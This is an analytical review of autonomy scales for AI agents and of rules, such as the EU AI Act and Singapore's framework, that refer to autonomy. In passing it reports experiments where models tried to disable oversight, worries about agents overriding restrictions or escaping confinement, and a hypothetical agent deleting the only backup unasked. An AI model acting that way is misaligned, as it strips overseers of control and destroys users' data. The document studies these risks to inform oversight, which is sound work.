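An expert group completed a report in Geneva in September 2026. On the last day, US and Russian diplomats had several safeguards cut from the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation that Tan summarises. The deleted text would have required AI weapons to operate predictably and reliably, and militaries to consider ethics when using them. Its most direct provision on human control would have required people to review military targets identified by an AI system before a strike.

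Tan notes that several provisions of the US directive resemble the deleted text. The two are similar on reliability, which the directive requires weapons to demonstrate in testing. But the deleted clause on reviewing targets went further than US policy, because Directive 3000.09 allows an autonomous weapon to attack a target that no person has reviewed. If the clause had applied to every weapon that uses AI to find targets, it would have required a human in the loop.

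The convention's members met again in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The wording weakened steadily over the final night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still provided for countries to "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

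The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This doesn't open treaty negotiations, and it leaves undecided what the instrument will contain and whether it will be binding. Russia and the United States can each veto any later move towards binding rules under the convention, so Løvold concludes that governments wanting such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

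## Proposed autonomy scales for AI agents

No scale for AI agents has the standing that J3016 has in driving or Directive 3000.09 has in the US military. Developers don't agree on what an agent is. As Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*, OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. One group of scales is based on what the user no longer has to do, as in OpenAI's definition, and another on what the software controls, as in Anthropic's. Others also include how capable an agent is or how much it can change.

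### What the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. The user is the person or other AI agent that makes the original request. The five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

The paper illustrates the levels with a single agent that can browse the web, operate a computer through its screen, run code and write documents. In the example, the user wants help researching how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

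At Level 1, the user is the operator and plans the research herself. The agent suggests search terms when she opens a browser, summarises a report when she presses a button, and proposes code when she starts analysing a dataset. It acts only when she calls on it or approves its suggestion.

At Level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data. The user can change anything the agent writes in their shared document, and can take over its work if it starts inventing references.

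At Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the planning and the work, and asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may not be able to edit its work or take over.

At Level 4 the user is an approver. Before the agent starts, she can specify which actions need her approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows her its plan without asking for comments, and contacts her only if it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. A Level 3 agent might ask what kind of report she wants, whereas a Level 4 agent chooses a format and asks her to confirm it.

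At Level 5 the user is an observer, and the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the agent's activity log and shut the agent down in an emergency, but can't correct it while it works. In the terms used for weapons, the user is still "on the loop", so Feng and colleagues' "fully autonomous" agent leaves a person more control than a weapon that nobody can recall.

Other schemes have started to use these roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to rate the risk of agents they build, adopts all five and recommends stricter controls at higher levels.

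### Autonomy as a design choice

The agent in the example has the same model, tools and surroundings at every level. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that developers decide an agent's level of autonomy and that it doesn't follow from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak agent can have a lot if its task is simple. For example, an agent that has only a calculator could run in the background all day without supervision. If this is right, a company can't justify removing approval steps just by showing that its agent has improved.

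Autonomy isn't completely separate from capability, though. A Level 3 agent has to judge when its user's advice would help, and a Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems. A developer can decide to build a Level 4 agent, but whether it behaves like one depends partly on its capabilities.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that the five roles don't help an organisation assess an agent's abilities or the consequences of giving it more freedom. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and use two scales. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns results when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5:

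- **A1:** a person calls the agent for one task at a time
- **A2:** the agent gives advice, and people carry it out
- **A3:** the agent acts under supervision
- **A4:** people set the goals and limits but don't approve individual steps
- **A5:** the agent makes decisions within policies that people have authorised

An organisation first rates the agent's capability, which limits its autonomy level, so a C3 agent can't go above A3. Reviewers then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable, and if even A1 is too risky, the organisation should redesign the application before using it. The choice depends largely on whether people can undo the agent's actions. They can usually reverse a coding agent's changes to a source-code repository, but not the commands an agent sends to a chemical plant. ExxonMobil applied the method to one of its data engineering agents and gave it a lower level than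 its capability would have permitted.

The two proposals conflict over the ceiling that Zheng and colleagues set on autonomy. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent would probably be C1 and so could not go above A1, although it runs safely by itself. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system can have more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table of ceilings has no such exception. The ceiling makes sense for open-ended work, where a weak agent will meet situations it can't handle, but less sense for something like an automatic backup program, which can barely reason and doesn't need anyone to approve each backup.

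### What the software controls

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, classify agents by how much an AI model controls the flow of a program, meaning which steps the program carries out and in what order. They have five levels:

- **Simple processor:** the model produces text, which has no effect on what the program does next
- **Router:** the model chooses between paths that developers have written
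- **Tool call:** the model chooses a function to run and the inputs to give it
- **Multi-step agent:** the model decides which step comes next and whether to continue
- **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes new code and runs it

A developer can often find an agent's level in Mitchell and colleagues' table by reading the program, without watching anyone use it. The level doesn't depend on whether a person approves the agent's steps. Feng and colleagues give the example of a research agent that can run code at all five of their levels. In Mitchell and colleagues' table, that agent is fully autonomous whenever it writes and runs its own analysis, even if the user checks every line.

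Elsewhere, the paper uses a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous agent can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that can run code only in a sealed-off test environment would presumably not count. The narrower definition is more useful because control depends on whether the agent can get past its limits, not on whether it can program.

### The argument against full autonomy

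Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't build agents at the top level. They examined how benefits and risks change as autonomy rises for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but small errors can compound over many steps, and an agent with access to more systems can leak or destroy more.

The top level adds a danger because an agent that writes its own code could create a security breach that its developers never anticipated, or override the restrictions on it. At the other four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" that would justify the added risk, and recommend keeping some human control over agents.

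"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" cites a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is good evidence for keeping an independent check on a machine when so much is at stake. It is weaker evidence about agents that write code, because the fault did not involve a program exceeding its limits.

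*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different definition. It uses a three-level scale from 1990, on which a system can achieve objectives that people set, adapt to changes in its surroundings, or develop its own objectives. The paper calls AI fully autonomous if it reaches the third level and has no responsible human oversight. A coding agent that only pursues goals people set therefore doesn't qualify, though it could under Mitchell and colleagues' definition. The paper makes 12 arguments and cites experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly pushed them to pursue a goal.

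One argument for full autonomy is that people slow AI down, so removing them would speed up progress. Adewumi and colleagues answer that this would leave people without a meaningful role and reduce their autonomy. That answer is weakest where speed saves lives, as in missile defence.

Another reply is that general-purpose AI could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such AI might be beneficial but argue that developers should build it, if at all, in a form people can control. Some philosophers think the worry is misplaced because an AI could never rationally change its final goal. Adewumi and colleagues respond that being able to reconsider a goal is a mark of intelligence. They also doubt that safety training and testing by AI companies are enough, since companies that use these methods still find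 dangerous behaviour in their models.

Feng and colleagues offer a more limited defence of Level 5. They accept that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but think it could be justified in a closed environment, or where the material is too complex for a user to follow and her involvement would only make the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people want. They add that safety researchers worry about capable agents escaping from closed environments.

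*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) raises a different difficulty for the ban. An agent might need to adjust its own objectives to make decisions that involve competing values. It would need to do so only within limits short of full autonomy, but the boundary may be hard to draw. The paper leaves open whether the risk is worth taking.

Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. Feng and colleagues' Level 5 agent has an off switch, so defending it does not mean defending an agent that can override its restrictions. The case against full autonomy is strong for an agent that nobody could stop, but much weaker when applied to all agents that write and run code, because people can confine many of them and check their work.

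### Capability that unlocks autonomy

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separated capability from autonomy before the recent scales for agents appeared. It proposed levels for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. One scale rates performance from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" and notes whether a system is narrow or general. A separate scale has six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent.

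In their view, more capable AI "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people may still choose a lower one. For instance, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a learner might turn the automation off for a driving test.

The scales by Morris and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues are easy to confuse because both have levels named "consultant" and "collaborator". In the Morris scale, the consultant is the AI, which acts only when a person calls on it, and this level is below collaborator. In the Feng scale, the consultant is the user, and the level is above collaborator.

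In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed fully autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and thought they would probably need general AI at one of the two highest performance levels on their scale. In 2025, Feng and colleagues placed two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at Level 5 of their own scale. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because Morris and colleagues were predicting when full autonomy would work well, and a developer can leave an agent unsupervised long before then. Morris and colleagues also expected a fully autonomous AI to know when to consult people, whereas Feng and colleagues' Level 5 agent has no way to consult anyone.

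Later work on AGI has focused on measuring capability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the 2023 levels as a first step and proposes a framework based on cognitive abilities. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses numerical thresholds. For example, a system must keep improving for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain to count as "self-improving AI". Such a threshold could help identify systems that need closer supervision, but it does not measure whether anyone is supervising them.

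### Four ratings instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each agent a profile with four ratings, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far the agent can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings. Goal complexity covers how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They worked out four profiles:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
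|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, so a rule based on autonomy alone would treat them alike. But AlphaGo can only affect a game of Go, while Claude can operate a browser and other software.

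The efficacy rating combines the size of an agent's effects with the type of environment, which can be simulated, mediated (where people must carry out the agent's suggestions) or physical. An agent with minor effects in a physical environment gets a 3, the same as one with intermediate effects in a mediated environment.

None of these three types of environment fits some software agents well. For example, an agent that transfers money through a bank's computer system needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude mainly in the mediated environment but concede that it can affect the world more directly through other software. They describe the efficacy ratings as initial guidance that needs refining, and suggest that reversibility and speed could be added.

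The ratings are also meant to guide oversight. An agent with an autonomy rating of 1 might need only periodic review, whereas one rated 4 might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. A profile applies to a particular deployment, so the same model can need a new profile when a developer gives it tools or memory.

### Scales modelled on driving

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels of autonomy, modelled on J3016. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for the security of online computing. He presented the levels as an invitation to discuss the idea, not as a finished standard.

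At Level 0, the AI only provides information, and people take all the actions. At Level 1, a person approves each action before the AI carries it out. At Level 2, the person approves a whole plan, such as a reorganisation of a company's code, and the AI makes the dozens of changes without asking about each one. At Level 3, the AI acts alone within set boundaries, such as approving expenses up to $1,000, and refers everything else to a person. At Level 4, people monitor the AI and intervene if something looks wrong. At Level 5, the AI sets its own goals, which Reavis thinks no business should allow today.

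He recommends that the higher the level, the more senior the person who authorises it should be, from a business owner at Level 1 to executives at Level 4. He also insists that software must enforce the boundaries. He argues that a policy allowing an agent to change only test systems is "meaningless" if the agent can still reach the live ones.

Reavis chose the driving levels because he believes regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers understand them. The Law Commissions found otherwise when they considered those levels for British law. Reavis's scale could add to the confusion, because a Level 4 car needs nobody to watch it, while his Level 4 depends on people who may have to watch around the clock.

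*A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) borrows J3016's structure for agents that work with data. People supervise at its Level 3 while the agent takes the lead, whereas the user of a Level 3 car doesn't have to supervise the driving. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) draws on driving and surgical robotics but has only three levels for medical agents. A clinician confirms every decision at Level 1 and reviews the agent's output before acting on it at Level 2. No current system fully achieves Level 3.

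The scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) follows the logic of the driving levels more closely. It also runs from 0 to 5, and at Level 3 an agent can decide when to return control to a person, much as a Level 3 car has to detect its limits and alert the user.

### Permission for the wrong steps

Suppose an agent tidying up a company's customer database asks 40 times in one afternoon for permission to rename a column, then deletes the only backup without asking.

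A rater who counted the agent's requests would conclude that it has little autonomy, but it doesn't quite fit any level on Feng and colleagues' scale. Agents at Levels 1 to 4 are supposed to get the user's approval for consequential actions, and this one did not. At Level 5 the user isn't involved at all, but this user answered 40 questions.

Mitchell and colleagues would classify an agent that deletes a backup as a multi-step agent, or as fully autonomous if it wrote its own program to do so. Their levels don't depend on whether the agent asks the user anything, so harmless questions can't make it look safer than it is. But an agent that asks before deleting the backup would get the same level as one that doesn't.

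Morris and colleagues might call the agent a collaborator, because it coordinates with the user so often. They also say that this level may work well only if an AI can identify when to ask for help, so the company has probably given the agent more autonomy than its abilities justify. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, an agent with an autonomy rating of 3 relies on people for "critical determinations", so this one doesn't qualify. The company could learn from the agent's efficacy rating that it can do lasting damage, but not that it does so without approval.

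Mirsky's scale produces the most awkward result because it ranks the more dangerous agent lower. An agent that can't tell when to hand over control is at Level 2, below one that can. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at Level 2 because, although they send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, they can't reliably recognise when to defer to their owners. A law that imposed stricter duties only from Level 3 upwards would miss such agents.

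Zheng and colleagues handle the case best. At A3, an action taken without approval must be reversible or have some safeguard against harm. Deleting the only backup meets neither condition, so the agent would need permission to operate at A4, which requires a much stronger justification. Reavis could assign Level 1 to renaming and Level 3 or 4 to deleting. He considers giving separate actions separate levels but worries that this would make the system unwieldy.

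### Approval switched off halfway

Suppose an agent asks before every action, including deletions, and the user reads and answers each request until noon. She then turns on automatic approval and goes to a meeting.

J3016 deals with a similar change by giving each feature of a car its own level. Feng and colleagues' scale is harder to apply because it classifies an agent by its design, and the developer designed both modes. The user was at least an approver in the morning and close to an observer in the afternoon, although she could still return and take over. The safest approach is to classify the agent by the highest level its settings allow. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would do this, since each would state a maximum level.

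When the only person checking an agent leaves, the agent's level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale stays the same, because the model still controls the same steps of the program. That rating is accurate, but it doesn't reflect the loss of human checking. On Morris and colleagues' scale, autonomy depends on how users as well as designers choose to work with an AI, so the agent's autonomy rises while its capability stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would also raise only the autonomy rating, but someone would have to notice the change and update the agent's profile.

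On Reavis's scale, the agent has moved from Level 1 to Level 3 if software still enforces boundaries, and to something like Level 4 if it doesn't. Under his rules, an executive should authorise Level 4, so an ordinary user shouldn't be able to reach it with one click. He suggests an agent might drop to a lower level automatically when something seems wrong, but he doesn't discuss users who raise the level themselves.

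The answer is clearest under Zheng and colleagues' method, because the organisation sets the allowed level and the user can't change it. If the agent's allowed level is A3, automatic approval is acceptable for actions that people can undo or that have other safeguards. Any other action the agent takes under automatic approval exceeds its permission. An inspector could prove this only if the company had recorded both the allowed level and when the user changed the setting.

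| Scale | What it measures | Who assigns the level | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The developer | How much harm an action could do |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission, separately | The organisation using the agent | Separate levels for an agent's different actions |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program | Not specified, but a developer could find it from the code | Whether a person approves the steps |
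| Adewumi and colleagues | Whether the AI adapts or sets its own objectives | Not specified | Who approves actions towards a set objective |
| Morris and colleagues | How people and AI work together, alongside capability | Designers and users choose the way of working | Which actions need approval |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Not specified | Direct action through online systems |
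| Reavis | What people approve, limit or monitor | The organisation, with senior approval for higher levels | How to verify the level in use |
| Mirsky | How independently the agent works, including when it hands back control | Researchers, in the case of *Agents of Chaos* | How much harm the agent could do |

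## Measuring an agent's autonomy, and the rules that refer to it

Placing an agent on any of these scales requires evidence of how it works. Researchers have gathered this evidence by reading agents' code, recording how people use them, and reviewing what developers publish. The results can differ for the same product, which would be a serious problem for a law that based duties on an agent's level. Existing rules mostly avoid this by basing duties on an agent's use and its risks.

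### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, rated agents without running them. An agent's orchestration code connects its language model to its tools and determines when it must stop and consult a person. Cihon and colleagues read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and rated each on five attributes:

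| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Any action that code can carry out |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that keeps the agent from directly changing its host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, but with a limit on their number | No limit |
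| Human involvement | Agent always consults the user | Agent consults the user on when to stop | Agent never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The first two attributes describe the agent's possible impact and the other three describe oversight. Raters look for particular settings, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which a developer can set to "always", "terminate" or "never". They also assume that an agent can run any code unless the developer has explicitly switched this off.

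Two of the applications, Langflow and GPT-Academic, got the highest autonomy rating for actions, environment and orchestration. But GPT-Academic always consults its user and Langflow never does.

Eight of the ten applications could run any code, and seven never consulted the user. These proportions may not hold for agents in general, since the sample consisted of popular or otherwise significant projects. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, so whoever writes the defaults strongly influences how much oversight agents get. Composio was an exception and consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container.

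The method requires some judgment. Three researchers rated every application, and their overall agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to assess.

Some of the final ratings are also puzzling. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having one component that needs a person and others that don't. Under their own rule, this mixture belongs in the middle category for human involvement, but Dream Team got the highest autonomy rating and GraphRAG the lowest.

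Someone can read a setting correctly and still misjudge an agent's autonomy. An AutoGen agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. The code also doesn't show which approvals matter. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on the kinds of action the person approves, but their ratings don't cover this.

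### Recording use

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic analysed whole sessions of its coding agent Claude Code and a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

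The increase was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to it, along with better models. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model can do the same work in less time and would therefore appear less autonomous.

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product around ten times.

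Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The figures also don't show whether anyone was watching during uninterrupted turns.

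The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% to get approval or confirmation. A user who turns on automatic approval may therefore still have to answer questions.

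Anthropic had Claude estimate the risk and autonomy of the tool calls on scales from 1 to 10. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A regulator that used autonomy alone to decide which of these agents to inspect first would choose the one that checks computer systems.

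About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest to 67% on highly complex ones.

The human involvement figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But a customer might have an employee review an agent's work in another system, which Anthropic would not see. Anthropic could not always distinguish real actions from tests, so it doesn't know whether the financial trades in its data took place. All the data come from one company's models, and Claude Code is mostly for programming, where people can test the results more easily than in law or medicine.

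Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that this isn't directly comparable with a 45-minute turn, because METR's figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. METR also tested the model without human interaction or real consequences, so the comparison is better evidence of capability than of how much autonomy would be safe.

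The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, so its figures are probably out of date. A later Anthropic analysis extends to April 2026 and covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. It examines, among other things, whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex technical work.

### Reviewing what developers publish

Outsiders usually don't have access to an agent's code or logs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. Of these agents, 23 are entirely closed-source products.

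They used the five levels based on the user's role, from operator at Level 1 to observer at Level 5. Most of the agents work at several levels, so Staufer and colleagues give ranges for each type of product instead of a count for each level:

| Type of product | Number of agents | Typical levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while a customer designs the agent, 3 to 5 once it is running |

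Individual products don't always fit these ranges. ChatGPT Agent is in the chat group but operates at Levels 2 to 4, because it can act on websites and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Perplexity's browser agent Comet is at Levels 4 to 5, and users can't easily steer it once it has started. HubSpot's Breeze agents can reach Level 5 when a change in a company's data triggers them.

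The project's website, the AI Agent Index, counts 13 agents at "frontier levels of autonomy", but developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

Staufer and colleagues also found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, carry out tasks autonomously but had no documented way to be stopped. Some of these may have a stop button that the documents don't mention, since the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

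The index includes only agents that can work at Level 2 or above, so it can't be used to estimate how common less autonomous agents are. For products that let customers build agents, Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version a customer could readily set up, which may be far more capable than the one a typical customer uses.

### Three answers about one product

Claude Code is in both the index and Anthropic's study. Cihon and colleagues did not rate it, but it can edit files and run commands, so it would presumably get their highest autonomy rating for actions. Its default settings, however, require it to ask before each action. The index groups it with chat products, which typically work at Levels 1 to 3. But in more than 40% of sessions, the most experienced users let it run without approving anything, which is closer to Level 4 or 5.

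These findings don't contradict each other, because code is evidence of what an agent could do, settings of what its user permits, and logs of what it did.

Suppose two developers install the same version of a coding agent. One keeps the default settings and approves 60 commands in an afternoon, including several that change a live database. The other turns on automatic approval and has the agent summarise some old files. An inspector who read only the code would rate the two agents as equally autonomous. An inspector who checked the settings would rate the second as more autonomous, even though the logs would show that the first did far more that could have caused damage, always with permission.

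The evidence an inspector needs depends on the question. She needs the code and the settings to work out what could go wrong tomorrow, but to find out whether a company broke its own limits last month, she needs the logs and a record of the settings at the time.

Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and argues that tests before release therefore can't fully establish how autonomous an agent will be. This is true of autonomy in use, but the developer decides whether the product offers automatic approval and whether it is on by default, and an inspector can check both before release.

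### How rules refer to autonomy

Rules and guidance for AI agents give autonomy several different roles:

| Rule or guidance | Role of autonomy | What triggers the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, definition of an AI system | Minimum condition | No oversight duty by itself | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One factor in how much oversight is needed | High-risk use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
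| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | One factor in designating a model | Designation of the model | Applies since August 2025 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Part of the reason for the guidance | None, since compliance is voluntary | Updated May 2026 |
| US guidance on unmanned systems | Basis for defining levels | None | Published 2005 |

### The EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the EU AI Act applies its general rules for AI systems and models to agents and doesn't treat them as a separate category.

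The Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This phrase sets a minimum condition rather than a scale. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that a system needs only "some degree of independence of action". A program that needs a person to type in data can meet this condition if it then produces a recommendation by itself. Almost every AI agent would meet it, so the definition doesn't distinguish an agent that asks before every step from one that never asks.

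The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, a classification that depends on use. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper, lists hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas with high-risk systems.

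An agent that only recommends which job applicants to interview can therefore be high-risk, which brings stricter oversight duties. An agent that reorganises a company's files all night without supervision is more autonomous but usually isn't high-risk.

Whether a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. A business that repurposes a general agent to screen job applicants may take on the provider's duties. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers the draft a strong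 indication of the Commission's likely approach.

Article 14 requires oversight measures for high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it safely. These people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

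The duty can therefore become stricter as autonomy increases, but Article 14 has no numbered levels and no threshold at which a particular measure becomes compulsory. Its most specific requirement depends on what the system is used for. An organisation must have two competent people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before acting on it. Some policing and border control uses are exempt from this requirement.

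This flexibility makes compliance harder to check. The position paper describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that an agent has a stop button, but not that the person in charge would notice when to press it.

Article 14 also doesn't specify what evidence shows how autonomous an agent is. The words "designed to operate" in the Act's definition suggest starting with the code and the available settings. On that reading, a provider that offers automatic approval should plan oversight for an agent with that setting on, even if most customers keep it off.

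Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to prescribe particular forms of oversight, such as a person approving every action. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, and most of Article 14 already takes this approach. Anthropic's data indicate that people approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience, which supports part of its argument. The data don't establish that approving fewer actions is as safe, because the study counted approvals and interruptions but not the mistakes that users missed. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in rules that allow long unattended runs.

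None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. It also keeps a grace period for systems already on the market, which a system loses when its design changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so which updates count as significant will matter a great deal.

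Autonomy has a more direct role in the rules on general-purpose models, which already apply. The European Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must then manage the model's systemic risks, including those from its use in agents. The designation applies to the model, not to any particular agent built on it.

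### Singapore and the United States

Singapore published guidance specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework, updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

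Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts, none of which is an autonomy level: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly. An organisation starts from the risks of what it plans to do with an agent, much as a provider does under the EU Act, but the framework sets no penalty for ignoring its advice.

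Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they get from other companies. A business whose agent causes harm therefore can't defend itself just by pointing out that it didn't have to follow the framework.

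In 2005, long before today's agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, published a framework that defines autonomy levels for unmanned systems. As Cihon and colleagues report, the framework defines a fully autonomous system as one expected to accomplish its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". Its levels also depend on factors such as how complex the mission is and how difficult the environment is.

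Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which can run all day without supervision, would count as fully autonomous under this definition. But it would presumably be rated at a low level, because its mission is simple and its environment is easy. A law that used the framework's term "fully autonomous" would therefore cover many harmless programs, and lawmakers would still have to decide which of them need oversight.

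## Whether a person assigned to supervise can do it

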